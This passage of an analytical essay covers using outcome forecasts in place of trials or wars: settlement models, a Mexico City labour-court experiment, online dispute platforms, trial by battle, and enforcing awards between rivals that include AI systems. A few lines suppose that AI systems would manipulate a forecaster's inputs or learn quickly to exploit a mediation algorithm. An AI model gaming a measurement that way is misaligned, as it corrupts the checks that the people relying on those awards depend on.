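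For AI systems, this problem would be worse if awards replaced fights, because there would be no new fights to check the forecasts against. The systems would also have a reason to influence the forecaster. In a contest worth 100, raising the forecast by 10 percentage points would be worth 10, so a system might invest in whatever the forecaster measured, even if that would be useless in a real fight.

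## Whether a shared forecast makes the parties settle

Even a reliable forecast prevents a trial only if it changes whatever was stopping the parties from settling. If the obstacle is optimism, they don't have to believe the forecast completely. In the running example, where the stakes are 100 and a trial costs each side 10, a plaintiff who puts its chance of winning at 70% and a defendant who puts it at 40% go to trial. If each moves halfway towards a forecast of 55%, their estimates become 62.5% and 47.5%, and both prefer any payment between 52.5 and 57.5 to a trial.

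If private information is the obstacle to settlement, the effect of a shared forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. In the screening example, only the defendant knows where the plaintiff's chance of winning lies between 30% and 70%. A forecaster with only the plaintiff's facts will always answer 50%, which the plaintiff already knew, so nothing changes. A forecaster who has seen some of the defendant's evidence can narrow the plaintiff's uncertainty, which can prevent trials just as partial disclosure does.

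A forecast does nothing for a defendant who wants a precedent. Both sides in that example already agreed on the odds.

### Who would buy a forecast

Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, asks whether the parties would pay for a forecast themselves. In the model, a company sells a perfect prediction of the verdict, and neither side has private information. The parties can settle before either buys the prediction. A buyer can prove what the prediction was or keep it secret.

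A plaintiff who buys a prediction will show it if it is favorable and hide it if it is not. The defendant knows about the purchase, so it takes silence to mean that the prediction was unfavorable to the plaintiff and refuses to pay, and the plaintiff drops the claim. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the defendant buys, so one purchase by either side informs both.

Suppose both sides agree that the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning 100, and a trial would cost the plaintiff 10 and the defendant 30. If they split the gains from settling equally, they settle for 70. If a forecast told them who would win, they would settle for 110 when the plaintiff was going to win and for nothing otherwise, which averages 66. The defendant saves 4 because it no longer pays extra to avoid an expensive trial over a claim that would have failed. If the defendant must pay 2 for the forecast, it expects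 to spend 68 and the plaintiff expects to receive 66, so both prefer to settle for 67 before the defendant buys it. The forecast's availability therefore lowers the payment by 3 even though nobody buys it. Gans suggests that sellers will respond by offering subscriptions, since a law firm doesn't know which side it will be on in future cases.

Parties with different beliefs will buy a forecast. In a dispute over 100 with trial costs of 10 each, a plaintiff who estimates its chance of winning at 70% expects an average of 70 from settling after a forecast, compared with 60 from a trial. A defendant who estimates the plaintiff's chance at 40% expects to pay 40 instead of 50. Each would spend up to 10 on the forecast, and they can't settle beforehand because each expects the forecast to prove it right. Optimists in Vasserman and Yildiz's model wait for new evidence for the same reason. Once the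 forecast arrives, the parties no longer disagree, and they settle.

Because one purchase informs both sides, each would rather the other paid for the forecast. Gans avoids this problem by assuming that trial costs differ enough for the seller to find a price only one side will pay, and leaves joint purchases for later work. In this example, the parties could share any price up to 20. Parties may also buy a forecast when they would settle without one. With estimates of 60% and 45%, they would settle for 52.5, but each expects to gain 7.5 from a forecast. Strong sales would therefore be poor evidence that forecasts prevent trials.

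The cost rule changes who wants the forecast. The table shows the most each side in the model would pay for it when a trial costs each side 10.

| Estimates of the plaintiff's chance | American rule | English rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% (trial without a forecast) | Plaintiff 10, defendant 10 | Plaintiff 13, defendant 4 |
| 60% and 45% (settlement without a forecast) | Plaintiff 7.5, defendant 7.5 | Plaintiff 13, defendant 3.5 |

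Under the English rule, a prediction that the plaintiff will lose is worth more to the plaintiff, who can drop the claim and avoid paying both sides' costs. It is worth less to the defendant, who would pay no costs after winning. Gans concludes that the English rule raises the highest price a seller can charge for a prediction when the parties would have settled anyway, and lowers it when they would have gone to trial. The second conclusion fails in this example, where the highest price rises from 10 to 13, although the sum of what the two sides would pay falls from 20 to 17.

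Gans expects the main results to hold for imperfect forecasts too, although parties would pay less for them. But the reasoning requires each side to know whether the other has bought a forecast, and a party that can buy one secretly can pretend that it didn't.

### A trial of forecasts in Mexico City

The best evidence comes from a court that gave the parties forecasts. For *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) worked with Mexico City's labour court, where most plaintiffs are dismissed workers claiming severance pay. The court received more than 35,000 cases a year and finished fewer than 30,000. About 55% of cases settled.

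Both sides were overconfident. In the first group of cases, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, and the firms' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68%. The forecasting model gave the workers a 41% chance. Few workers knew the law well, and only 27% of those surveyed knew that the basic entitlement was 90 days' pay.

The researchers trained their models on 2,158 closed cases for the first phase and 5,005 for the later phases. The models used facts from the worker's initial filing, such as wage, working hours and years at the firm, to predict how the case would end and how much the worker would collect. In randomly selected cases, a member of the research team gave the parties a one-page forecast and spent about five minutes explaining it.

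| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March to May 2016 | October 2016 to February 2017 | May 2017 to August 2018 |
| Who received the forecast | Those present at a hearing, at any stage of the case | Those present at the first hearing | Dismissed workers who had not yet hired a lawyer |
| Settlement rate without it | 6% on the day | 16% on the day | 39% within two months |
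| Increase with it | About 5 points | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |

The working paper estimates the phase 1 increase at about 75%. The published version, *Information and bargaining through agents* (Sadka et al., 2024), reports that settlement rates nearly doubled overall. The phase 2 result alone narrowly missed statistical significance, even by a lenient test.

After 42 months, when almost 90% of the cases from the first two phases had ended, the effect on settlement was nearly as large as on the first day, so the extra settlements did not simply replace later ones. They mainly replaced judgments that gave the worker nothing. Such judgments were about 7 percentage points less common among cases that received the forecast, and settlements were about 6.5 points more common.

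It is less clear whether workers ended up with more money. After discounting each payment for delay and subtracting private lawyers' fees, Sadka and colleagues found no significant change in average payouts. On a measure that gives more weight to small payouts, workers who had received the forecast in person did significantly better, probably because some who would have lost got a modest settlement, while a few gave up a chance of a large award. Two months after the phase 3 forecasts, workers who had received one were also less likely to report trouble paying for food or basic services.

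These results support the optimism view, but the change in beliefs was small. Phase 3 workers began with an average estimate of 89% and lowered it by only 6 points after seeing the forecast. In phase 2, the two sides received different sheets. Both sheets gave the expected settlement, but the worker's sheet added the share of workers who collected nothing, while the firm's added the average amount collected by workers who won. In phase 3, only the worker received a forecast. So the experiment tested something broader than a shared estimate of the odds, and part of the effect may have come from showing each side what it stood to lose.

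The opportunity to negotiate may also have mattered. After explaining the forecast at a hearing, the researchers asked whether the parties wanted to talk with a court conciliator, an official who helps people settle. J-PAL's *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates* describes another group in phase 1 that the researchers asked to meet with a conciliator without seeing a forecast. Same-day settlements rose by about 5 points in that group too, so talking with a neutral person seems to have worked about as well as a statistical model. A leaflet that only advertised the conciliators had no effect, so awareness of the service can't explain the results.

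### Why the worker had to be present

In the first two phases, the forecast made settlement more likely when the worker came to the hearing, which happened in 18% of cases, but had almost no effect when only the lawyer came. In phase 1, when the worker was present, 19% of cases without a forecast settled that day, and the forecast raised that rate by 15.5 percentage points.

Workers who attend their hearings might already be more willing to settle. To check this, Sadka and colleagues used hearing times, which the court assigns at random. Workers were more likely to attend the earliest and latest hearings of the day, and when the researchers used this pattern to account for differences between workers who attended and those who didn't, the result was much the same. The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, but few workers in the study had public ones.

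If the lawyers had later passed the forecasts on to their clients, more of those clients should have settled in the following months. Among cases with an absent worker, the settlement rate without a forecast rose from 11% to 44% over 42 months, and it was no higher when the lawyer had received a forecast.

A private lawyer in this court usually takes 30% of whatever the client collects, but the two can still have different interests in settling. A lawyer with 30 other cases can take more risk on any one of them, and can usually wait longer for the money. Suppose an employer offers a worker 25 now, and a judgment in three years has a 40% chance of bringing 100. If the worker values money a year away at a third less than money today, the judgment is worth only about 12 to the worker, who should accept the offer. A lawyer who discounts by 10% a year values the same judgment at about 30, so the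 lawyer's share is worth more if the worker refuses, and a forecast that persuaded the worker to settle would cost the lawyer money.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers deliberately hid the forecasts. In phase 1, plaintiffs' lawyers were as overconfident as their clients, so some may have thought the forecasts were wrong. An American experiment suggests that lawyers can ignore forecasts even without a financial reason. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted criminal sentences more accurately than the defenders did. The defenders used it so rarely that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentences. Some distrusted it because it lacked facts they knew about the case.

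Whatever the lawyers' motives, a forecast is more useful if it goes directly to the person who bears the result. The experiment influenced a 2019 Mexican law that requires workers to attend conciliation in person before they can sue.

### Platforms that propose a settlement

Online settlement platforms, such as the private services Cybersettle and Smartsettle, turn the parties' figures into a proposed payment. Courts adopted similar systems during the COVID-19 pandemic. Greiner, Danser and Gu (2023) argue in *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings* that the claimed benefits of the court systems lack empirical proof, and their own two field experiments broke down.

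A simple platform may not help parties settle. In the laboratory work reported in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, an automated settlement rule gave people a reason to misstate what they would accept, which tended to discourage agreement. The effect was weaker when the threat of disagreement was more credible.

Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt (2023), in *Experimental investigation of ODR systems*, calculated how many deals such misstatements should prevent. Two people divide 100 points, and each has a private outside option that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In half of all pairs, the outside options add up to more than 100, so no deal can benefit both. Under a sealed-bid rule like Chatterjee and Samuelson's, another 28% should agree despite the misstatements, because they have enough to gain. The remaining 22% could both benefit but should fail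 to agree, because each asks for too much.

A larger experiment from June 2026 tested whether an algorithm could prevent some of these deals from failing. Hakimov et al. (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, planned for 3,200 online participants, with 800 in each of four groups. Each person played four rounds with changing partners.

- One group bargained freely.
- In the second group, each person submitted one request. If the two requests added up to 100 or less, the platform gave each person their request plus half of what was left. Either could reject this proposal.
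- The third group used the same rule but could revise their requests once if they were incompatible.
- In the fourth group, an algorithm could step in when the requests were incompatible.

The algorithm uses data from the second group to estimate how people's requests relate to their real outside options. Suppose two people have outside options of 30 and 40 but ask for 55 and 60. Their requests total 115, so the ordinary rule recommends no deal. If the algorithm predicts outside options of 35 and 42, it divides the remaining 23 points equally and proposes 46.5 and 53.5. Both would do better by accepting.

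Such a rule could encourage people to ask for more, because a higher request raises the predicted outside option and therefore the proposed share. The algorithm also reduces the risk that an excessive request will end the talks. However, requests in the fourth group were not significantly different from those in the second. This is encouraging, although people had only four rounds to learn how to exploit the rule, and AI systems might learn faster.

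In July the researchers added 600 participants to test a stronger correction, which reduces each request by one and a half times the predicted exaggeration. In the example, it would treat the outside options as 25 and 33 and propose 46 and 54. The stronger correction lets the platform propose a deal in more disputes, but the platform will also offer someone less than their outside option more often. The trial registry has not yet published results on how often either version led to agreement.

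*An experiment on algorithmic mediation* (Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt, 2026) is a smaller study that will compare another algorithm with free bargaining among 480 people. It will also test whether seeing the other person's gender changes the result. The researchers plan to finish in March 2027.

### Rival forecasts and manipulated inputs

Each side may arrive with its own forecast. Suppose forecasts of the same case vary around the true chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a party orders five independent forecasts and keeps the most favourable, that forecast will typically be about 12 points too favourable. If both sides do this, their forecasts will be about 23 points apart, which is enough to cause a trial in the running example if each side believes its own. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on one forecaster before they see any results.

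The parties would also have to agree on the facts that go into the forecast. The Mexican model relied on workers' own reports of their wages and hours. Private lawyers in that court claimed 86% more than public lawyers in similar cases, though they recovered no more. If settlements followed the forecast, lawyers would have a reason to exaggerate any fact that raised it. Payroll records could expose some false figures, but many employers paid partly in cash.

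An accurate forecast can also reward bad behaviour. More than half of the workers who won judgments in the court's older cases collected nothing, often because employers hid their assets or went bankrupt. The model predicted what workers would collect, so employers' failure to pay lowered its forecasts. A worker may be wise to settle on those terms, but the employer still benefits from being able to avoid paying a judgment.

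### Claims that no court has decided before

Alexander's *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* raises a concern like Stiglitz's, that prediction tools could shut out people with novel claims and make the law less flexible. A plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning 100 will not spend 10 on a trial, even if winning would help thousands of others. If the defendant offers a small payment to avoid the risk of a precedent, the plaintiff has even less reason to continue.

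Better forecasts could also lead to more litigation. Alexander describes a Florida injury lawyer, Gregg Shavitz, who discovered by accident that some clients were owed unpaid wages and built one of the country's busiest practices in such claims. A model might find these overlooked claims more systematically. It would help much less with a legal argument that no court had yet accepted, so someone would still have to pay for test cases.

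The problem would be worse if judges used the same models as the parties. Niblett (2025), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, a talk on an empirical study of settlements, said that the effect of judges' use of AI on legal outcomes is underexplored. If judges followed the model, its forecasts would become more accurate whether or not they were right about the law. The parties would then settle according to how the model decides cases, and its mistakes would be harder to detect.

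### How to test whether better forecasts end trials

The Mexican experiment compared a forecast with no forecast, so it can't show how much the forecast's accuracy mattered. A better test would randomly assign disputes to receive an individual forecast, the average result for that type of claim, or no forecast, and give every pair of parties the same opportunity to negotiate. The researchers would give clients the information in person and record both sides' estimates before and after.

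If optimism causes most trials, the individual forecast should increase settlement most where the two sides' estimates were furthest apart. To test whether private information causes trials, another group could use a neutral forecaster who sees both sides' confidential evidence and reveals only the odds. If cases in that group still went to trial, that would suggest other causes, such as a party's desire for precedent or delay, or the lawyers' interests.

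The researchers would have to follow the cases for years and count trials separately from claims that plaintiffs dropped. They should not expect trials to disappear, because even when Mexican workers received the forecast in person in phase 1, about two thirds of their cases did not settle that day.

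## The case for adjudication as a cheaper substitute for war

A lawsuit that the parties can't settle ends with a judgment, but a dispute between states, or between AI systems that answer to no common authority, may end with a fight. Adjudication could replace the fight only if both sides expected to do better in court.

### When both sides prefer a court

Let *p* again be A's chance of winning a war, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> the two sides' war costs as shares of the prize. A court would give A an expected share *q* and cost them *k*<sub>A</sub> and *k*<sub>B</sub>. A expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war and *q* − *k*<sub>A</sub> from the court. B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> from war and 1 − *q* − *k*<sub>B</sub> from the court. Both prefer the court if

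*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>A</sub> < *q* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> − *k*<sub>B</sub>

In the running example, *p* is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1. If the court costs each side 0.02, *q* must lie between 0.52 and 0.68. The width of this range, 0.16, is the total cost the court saves.

If a court ignored strength and awarded A 0.3, A would have 0.28 after costs and would refuse, because it expects 0.5 from war. A forecast-based award of 0.6 would leave A with 0.58 and B with 0.38, each 0.08 better off than in a war. Both sides would still accept if the forecast were wrong by up to 8 percentage points in either direction.

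An award can help even when both sides know the odds, if one side doesn't know how much a war would cost the other. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A's chance of winning is 60%, and a war would cost A 10. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, and only B knows it. If A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand, it does best by demanding 75, and B fights 37.5% of the time. As with hidden trial costs, neither side would do better by fighting than by accepting the expected result, so an arbitrator who awarded A 60 would prevent every war.

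Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that awarding each side a share equal to its chance of winning always keeps the peace when the odds are common knowledge and only the costs of war are private. They also prove that, if those costs can be as low as zero, any procedure that guarantees peace must give each side a share that on average equals its chance of winning, whatever its costs. If the arbitrator gave more to sides that claimed low costs, every side would claim them. Fey and Ramsay assume that the arbitrator charges nothing. If it charged fees, two sides that both had almost no costs of war might still fight.

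A would also rather make its own demand than accept this award, because it averages about 66 from bargaining. B averages only 28. Two rivals that each expected to be in A's position half the time and in B's the other half would average 47 from bargaining and 50 from arbitration, so they should agree, before any particular dispute arises, to use an arbitrator.

### The objection that such awards reward power

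A forecast-based award gives more to the side that would win a fight, even if its claim is weak. If A's claim justifies only 30 of the 100, awarding it 60 because it is stronger looks like rewarding a robber for being strong.

But a fairer award may leave the victim worse off. If the court awards A 30, A goes to war and B can expect only 30. If the court awards A 60, A accepts and B keeps 38 after costs.

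The court can still give some weight to justice. Any award to A between 52 and 68 avoids war, so a court that thinks B has the better claim can choose 52. A third party could widen this range by raising A's war costs. A would accept an award of 30 if its war costs rose from 10 to at least 32, for example because other systems would refuse to trade with an aggressor.

This reply doesn't justify every award, because it compares the award only with a war between A and B and leaves out people outside the dispute who may have a claim to the prize. A court that awards more to the stronger side also gives both sides a reason to become stronger.

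### Why a cheaper court would hear more cases

When a court costs little to use, parties take to it some disputes they would otherwise have settled, as well as some they would otherwise have fought a war over. The table shows the effect of lowering the combined cost of a decision in the screening example, where the chances range from 30% to 70% and only the defendant knows them. It assumes that the decision reflects the true odds.

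| Combined cost of a decision | Disputes that reach a decision | Average cost per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 0 |
| 30 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 90% | 3.6 |

Replacing a war that costs 20 with a court that costs 4 raises the share of disputes that fail to settle from 50% to 90%, because the uninformed side risks less by holding out for more. The average cost per dispute still falls from 10 to 3.6. We should therefore expect far more court cases than there were wars, and the number of cases would be a poor measure of whether the court had failed.

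Cheaper adjudication can also raise costs. If a war would cost 40, every dispute in this example settles, so introducing the court would raise the average cost from 0 to 3.6. The case for a court is strongest where rivals already fight often, or where their fights harm bystanders, whose losses the table omits.

### When nobody can verify strength

Now suppose the court no longer knows the odds. A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. Equally matched sides each have a 50% chance of winning, and a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time. A strong side therefore puts its chance of winning at 65%, and with war costs of 10 it expects 55 from fighting.

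To guarantee peace, a court would have to give every strong side at least 55 on average. It would have to give weak sides the same, or they would claim to be strong. The court would then have to give out at least 110 in total, but the prize is worth only 100.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. No procedure can guarantee peace if the strongest possible A's expected chance of victory exceeds the strongest possible B's expected chance of defeat by more than the combined costs of war. Here the difference is 65 − 35 = 30 points, and the costs are only 20. If the costs were at least 30, a fixed division would always keep the peace, though other ways of bargaining might still fail.

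The theorem covers every form of negotiation, mediation and arbitration that meets these conditions:

- Each side's strength is independent of the other's, and both know what a war would cost.
- Neither side can prove how strong it is.
- Either side can reject the settlement and fight, even after seeing the terms.
- Nobody outside the dispute adds to the prize.

One solution is to drop the last condition. In the example, a third party could guarantee peace by adding 10 to the prize, but when wars cost little, the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the prize.

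*Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2008) proves that if either side can still fight after seeing the award, it doesn't help for a court to discourage false claims of strength by confiscating part of the prize instead of paying subsidies. The strongest side must receive what it expects from war, and confiscation leaves less to give it.

Penalties can work if the sides may refuse only before they hear the award. Fey and Ramsay show this with a different example, in which each side privately knows what it would gain from war and the two gains never add up to more than 100. Each side states its figure. If the figures total less than 100, each side receives what it stated. Otherwise, each receives its figure minus 100. Suppose A would gain 40 from war. If it says 60, it receives 60 two thirds of the time and loses 40 the rest of the time, for an average of about 27. If it says 40,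 it always gets 40. Honest sides are never penalized, but the third party must be powerful enough to make the threat of a penalty believable.

### What mediators and arbitrators add

A court that can't guarantee peace may still make war less likely. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares an arbitrator, who can enforce a decision, with a mediator, who can only recommend one. As in the last example, each side is either strong or weak, but in this model war destroys a fixed share of the prize. If the prize is worth 100 and war destroys a fifth of it, a strong side expects 64 from fighting a weak one, the weak side expects 16, and equally matched sides expect 40 each.

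The best arbitrator asks each side in private how strong it is. Two weak sides get 50 each, and a strong side facing a weak one gets about 60. If both say they are strong, the arbitrator withdraws 57% of the time and lets them fight. This discourages weak sides from lying, because a weak side that pretends to be strong may end up fighting a strong opponent.

A mediator can't use the same awards. A strong side that was offered 60 would realise that its opponent was weak and fight for 64. When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator instead offers the strong side 64 about 69% of the time and 50 otherwise. Two strong sides also get offers of 50, so a strong side that receives one can't tell what kind of opponent it faces. It expects exactly 50 from fighting, so it has no reason to refuse.

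| Procedure in this example | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| A fixed proposal of 50 each | 75% |
| The best simple direct talks | 21% |
| The best mediator | 14% |
| The best arbitrator with power to enforce | 14% |

Hörner and colleagues prove that, in their model, a mediator who manages information well enough always does as well as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. The model assumes that each side is either strong or weak, that the third party is unbiased and has no information or money of its own, and that it can commit to withdrawing when both sides say they are strong.

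That last assumption is demanding, because once both sides have revealed their strength, a 50–50 split would suit them better than war, and a mediator who cares about peace will want to propose it. A weak side that expects this has no reason to admit its weakness. Hörner and colleagues find that unless the mediator can commit to withholding that proposal, there is no arbitration scheme that both sides would join. If the mediator were a program that both sides could inspect, its commitment might be more believable than a diplomat's.

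It also matters that the adjudicator keeps its forecast for each dispute secret. If it published them, strong sides would learn when their opponents were weak and would then reject anything below 64. Direct talks produce more wars because they also reveal weakness.

An adjudicator that could measure both sides' strength itself, perhaps through inspections or simulated combat, would not need these tactics. It could award a strong side 80 against a weak one and 50 against an equal, and neither side would gain by fighting. Awards based on forecasts can therefore prevent every war in these examples, but only if the forecasts use evidence that neither side can fake rather than what the sides choose to report.

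### Trial by battle in medieval England

Medieval English courts offer a partial test of whether rivals settle when they can foresee the result of a fight. From the Norman Conquest until 1179, judges who couldn't tell who owned a piece of land usually ordered trial by battle, in which each party sent a champion to fight. A champion won by killing his opponent or making him surrender, and the defendant's champion also won if he was still standing at nightfall.

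Leeson's *Trial by Battle* (2011) argues that these trials worked like auctions for the disputed land. Better champions cost more, so the party who valued the land more usually hired the better one. In Leeson's model, if the land is worth 100 to one party and 60 to the other, they spend a total of 37.5 on champions, and the first party wins 62.5% of the time.

Once the parties knew which champions would fight, they could estimate the odds and settle. In one twelfth-century case, the champions had already entered the arena when Godfrey and Juliana de Shobnall agreed to share a holding. She took one acre at once, and he paid her 20 shillings. He kept the rest for life and left it to her. In another case, both champions sat down exhausted, and a prior let his opponent keep the land for 19 shillings a year. The prior could have held out for more, but he didn't know that his opponent's champion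 had gone blind during the fight.

Leeson cites the historian M. J. Russell's count of 598 cases from 1200 to 1250 that mention trial by battle. The parties formally pledged to fight in 226 of them, and champions fought in 123. Leeson infers that the parties settled nearly 80% of the 598 cases.

That figure probably overstates how often parties settled when they knew a fight was coming. Some battles never happened because a party died or failed to appear, and in other cases the record is missing. Even if every pledged battle that didn't take place had ended in a settlement, the rate after a pledge would be only 46%. At least 82 of the 123 fights were in criminal cases, where settlement may have worked differently. The cases also date from after 1179, when battle was no longer the usual way to decide land disputes. As the Lincoln Record Society's *Trial by Battle* (1920) explains, a defendant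 in the main action over land could choose between battle and a verdict of his neighbours, so the cases with battles were not a random sample.

The individual settlements still show that people would bargain, even at the last moment, when they could foresee the outcome of a fight. But settling that late couldn't recover the money they had already spent on champions. They would have saved more with a forecast before either side hired a champion.

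### Pitched battle as a verdict

According to the historian David Bell's review in The New Republic, the legal historian James Whitman argues in *The Verdict of Battle* (2012) that from the early eighteenth century to the mid-nineteenth, Western powers treated a pitched battle as a legal procedure with a binding result. An army could win a legitimate claim by driving its enemy from the field, without destroying the other army or ravaging the countryside, and diplomats then respected that claim in the peace talks.

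Whitman's main example is Silesia, which Frederick the Great of Prussia seized from Austria in the 1740s. In Whitman's account, even the Austrian ruler, Maria Theresa, accepted the conquest as legitimate after Frederick's victories at Mollwitz and Chotusitz. If this is right, rulers used a day's fighting in place of a much longer war, as a court would use a hearing.

Bell, whose own work Whitman attacks in the book, doubts that the practice was so general. The German states belonged to a common empire that encouraged them to argue in legal terms, so Silesia may be a special case. France backed the exiled Stuart claimants to the British throne for about sixty years after James II lost it. Colonial wars, most civil wars and the wars of the French Revolution didn't follow the supposed rule either. Bell also suggests that aristocratic ideas of honour may explain the restraint better than law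 does, and concludes that the "law of victory" was more an ideal than a practice. Jonathan Sumption, also reviewing the book, complains that Whitman's taste for paradox gets in the way of his judgement.

Silesia is a doubtful example, because Austria fought the Seven Years' War, which began in 1756, largely to win the province back. Maria Theresa may have accepted the verdict only while she expected to lose another war, as the acceptance condition would predict.

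The exceptions fit that condition too. A king who lost a province kept his throne and could expect to lose more by fighting on, but the Stuarts had already lost everything they wanted. The French Republic and its enemies didn't recognise each other's right to exist, so no award between them could leave both with something worth protecting. Whitman, as quoted in The American Conservative, writes that in the nineteenth century people stopped seeing battle as a wager between monarchs and began to see it as "the verdict of history". Rivals who believe history is on their side are unlikely to accept a forecast that they will probably lose.

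## What would make the losing side comply

A side that agrees to let a court decide a dispute may refuse to obey once it has lost. In a lawsuit the loser has little choice, because the state can seize its money or property. The article *International Tribunals* points out that courts for disputes between states have no such power. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) likewise notes that two firms in a contract dispute can save money by choosing arbitration over a trial, but that "arbitration has little to offer" if the loser can ignore the arbitrator.

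Domestic courts don't always collect judgments either, and the Mexican workers who won theirs received nothing. But those workers couldn't take the money by force, whereas a state that loses a ruling may use its army to fight instead of complying. The winner may also use what it gains to demand more later, and both sides may arm in advance to shift the forecast in their favor.

### When refusing costs more than complying

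In the running example of the disputed territory, a court that awards A 60 leaves B with 40 if B complies. If B refuses and A attacks, B expects only 30. A expects 50 from a war, which is also less than its award. Both sides therefore prefer the award to a war even without an enforcer, as long as the forecast still holds and A's threat to attack is believable. If A had only a 5% chance of winning, it would lose more by attacking than it could expect to gain, so B could safely ignore an award of 5 to A.

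B can also defy the court without causing a war, by handing over 52 and daring A to fight for the other 8. A expects 50 from fighting, so it would do better to take the 52. An award close to the forecast therefore removes the reason for war, but something else has to make the loser hand over the full award.

All-or-nothing awards are much harder to sustain. Suppose the territory can't be divided, and the court gives all of it to A with 60% probability and to B otherwise. Before the ruling, both sides prefer this lottery to war, which is why Powell treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem and not as a separate cause of war. But if B loses, it gets nothing by complying and expects 30 from fighting. B would comply only if it had deposited assets worth more than 30 with a third party and would forfeit them by fighting. A's deposit would have to exceed 50.

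Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, tested a lottery of this kind without deposits. They put 198 students into fixed pairs, and each pair disputed a 100-point prize, worth $1, in each of 30 rounds. A coin flip awarded the whole prize to one student. If either student rejected the result, both spent points in a contest where spending more raised the chance of winning. In theory, each would gain 25 points on average from the contest, so a student who cared only about money should never accept losing the coin flip.

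| | Coin flip imposed | Pairs could choose it for free | Pairs could choose it for 5 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes in which pairs used the coin flip | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Disputes that ended without a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |

Most losers accepted an award that nobody enforced, probably in part because they would face the same partner again. A pair that always accepts the coin flip averages 50 points each per round, compared with 25 from the contest. A loser who fights gains 25 now but gives up 25 in every later round if the partner stops cooperating. A loser therefore does at least as well by accepting if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. Strictly, this reasoning fails when everyone knows which round is the last, as the players did here, but many cooperated anyway.

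The stakes were tiny, and no contest could eliminate a player. A state that expects to destroy its rival does not need to worry about future disputes with it, although it may care about its reputation with others.

### When the award makes the winner stronger

Suppose A's award includes a mountain pass, and holding the pass would raise A's chance of winning a later war from 60% to 85%. A could then expect 75 from fighting and would accept no less, so B could keep at most 25. B expects 30 if it fights before giving up the pass, so it fights now. Both would be better off if A could bind itself to demand no more than 60.

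Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails if the shift in power exceeds the surplus from avoiding war. Here the shift is worth 25 and the surplus is 20. If the pass raised A's chance by only 15 points, B could keep up to 35 and might comply. But that assumes B would get the best terms A could accept. If A dictated the terms, B would get only 15, which is what it could then expect from a war. Powell finds that when the side gaining strength also makes the demands, a sudden shift of any size can cause a war if both sides are patient enough.

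Transferring the territory in small stages can prevent this. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which the two sides never fight if power changes smoothly as territory changes hands. Suppose the territory yields 10 a year, and income a year away is worth a tenth less than income now. If A first takes a quarter of the land and its chance of winning rises to 65%, B earns 7.5 this year and can fight next year for 25, which is worth 22.5 today. The total is 30, so B gains nothing by fighting now. If A took the pass at once, B could earn at most 10 this year and then fight for 5.

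In Fearon's model, though, the stages keep the peace but don't protect the award. A keeps demanding more, and B ends up with 30 in total instead of the 40 the court awarded it.

A deposit could protect the award itself. Once A holds the pass, it can gain 15 by fighting (75 instead of 60), so it does better by keeping its word if it would forfeit assets worth more than 15 by fighting. The third party must hold those assets where A can't seize them. Credit could help too, as Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. The most B can hope for after giving up the pass is 5 less than it expects from war. A could borrow slightly more than 5 and pay B at the handover, which B could rely on more than a promise to pay later.

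Even waiting for the court's decision may be dangerous. If attacking first raised either side's chance of winning by 15 points, A would expect 65 from a surprise attack and B would expect 45. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 could give both sides as much as they would expect from attacking first.

Staying armed to protect an award also uses up resources. If guarding its share of 60 used up 15 over the years, A would keep only 45 and might prefer a war worth 50, because victory would end the need for guards. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war.

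Finally, the leaders who decide whether to comply may not share their state's interests. Suppose A's leaders take 90% of what A has if they stay in office and 10% if they don't. If they accept an award of 60 and then have a 50% chance of staying in office, they expect 30. If victory would raise that chance to 80%, they expect about 44 from a war, or 34 even if they bore all of A's war costs. They would therefore reject the award even though it is good for A.

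### Arming to get a better award

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) examines how the prospect of peace talks affects the decision to arm. In its model, each side secretly chooses whether to arm before a dispute begins. As in the earlier mediation example, suppose that war destroys a fifth of a prize of 100 and an armed side beats an unarmed one 80% of the time. Suppose also that arming costs 9.

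Without talks, an unarmed side concedes 64 to an armed one, and two armed sides fight. If half of all sides arm, an armed side expects 52 before subtracting the cost of arming, and an unarmed side expects 43. Arming costs 9, so neither side would gain by switching.

| Procedure | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war | What the two sides keep in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 86 |
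| Face-to-face talks | 56% | 28% | 84 |
| The best mediator | 44% | 17% | 89 |
| An adjudicator that sees strength and awards the forecast | 100% | 0% | 82 |

The second row assumes that talks let two armed sides make peace 10% of the time. This makes any given dispute less dangerous, but the risk of war with another armed side was what discouraged arming, so more sides arm and wars become more common overall.

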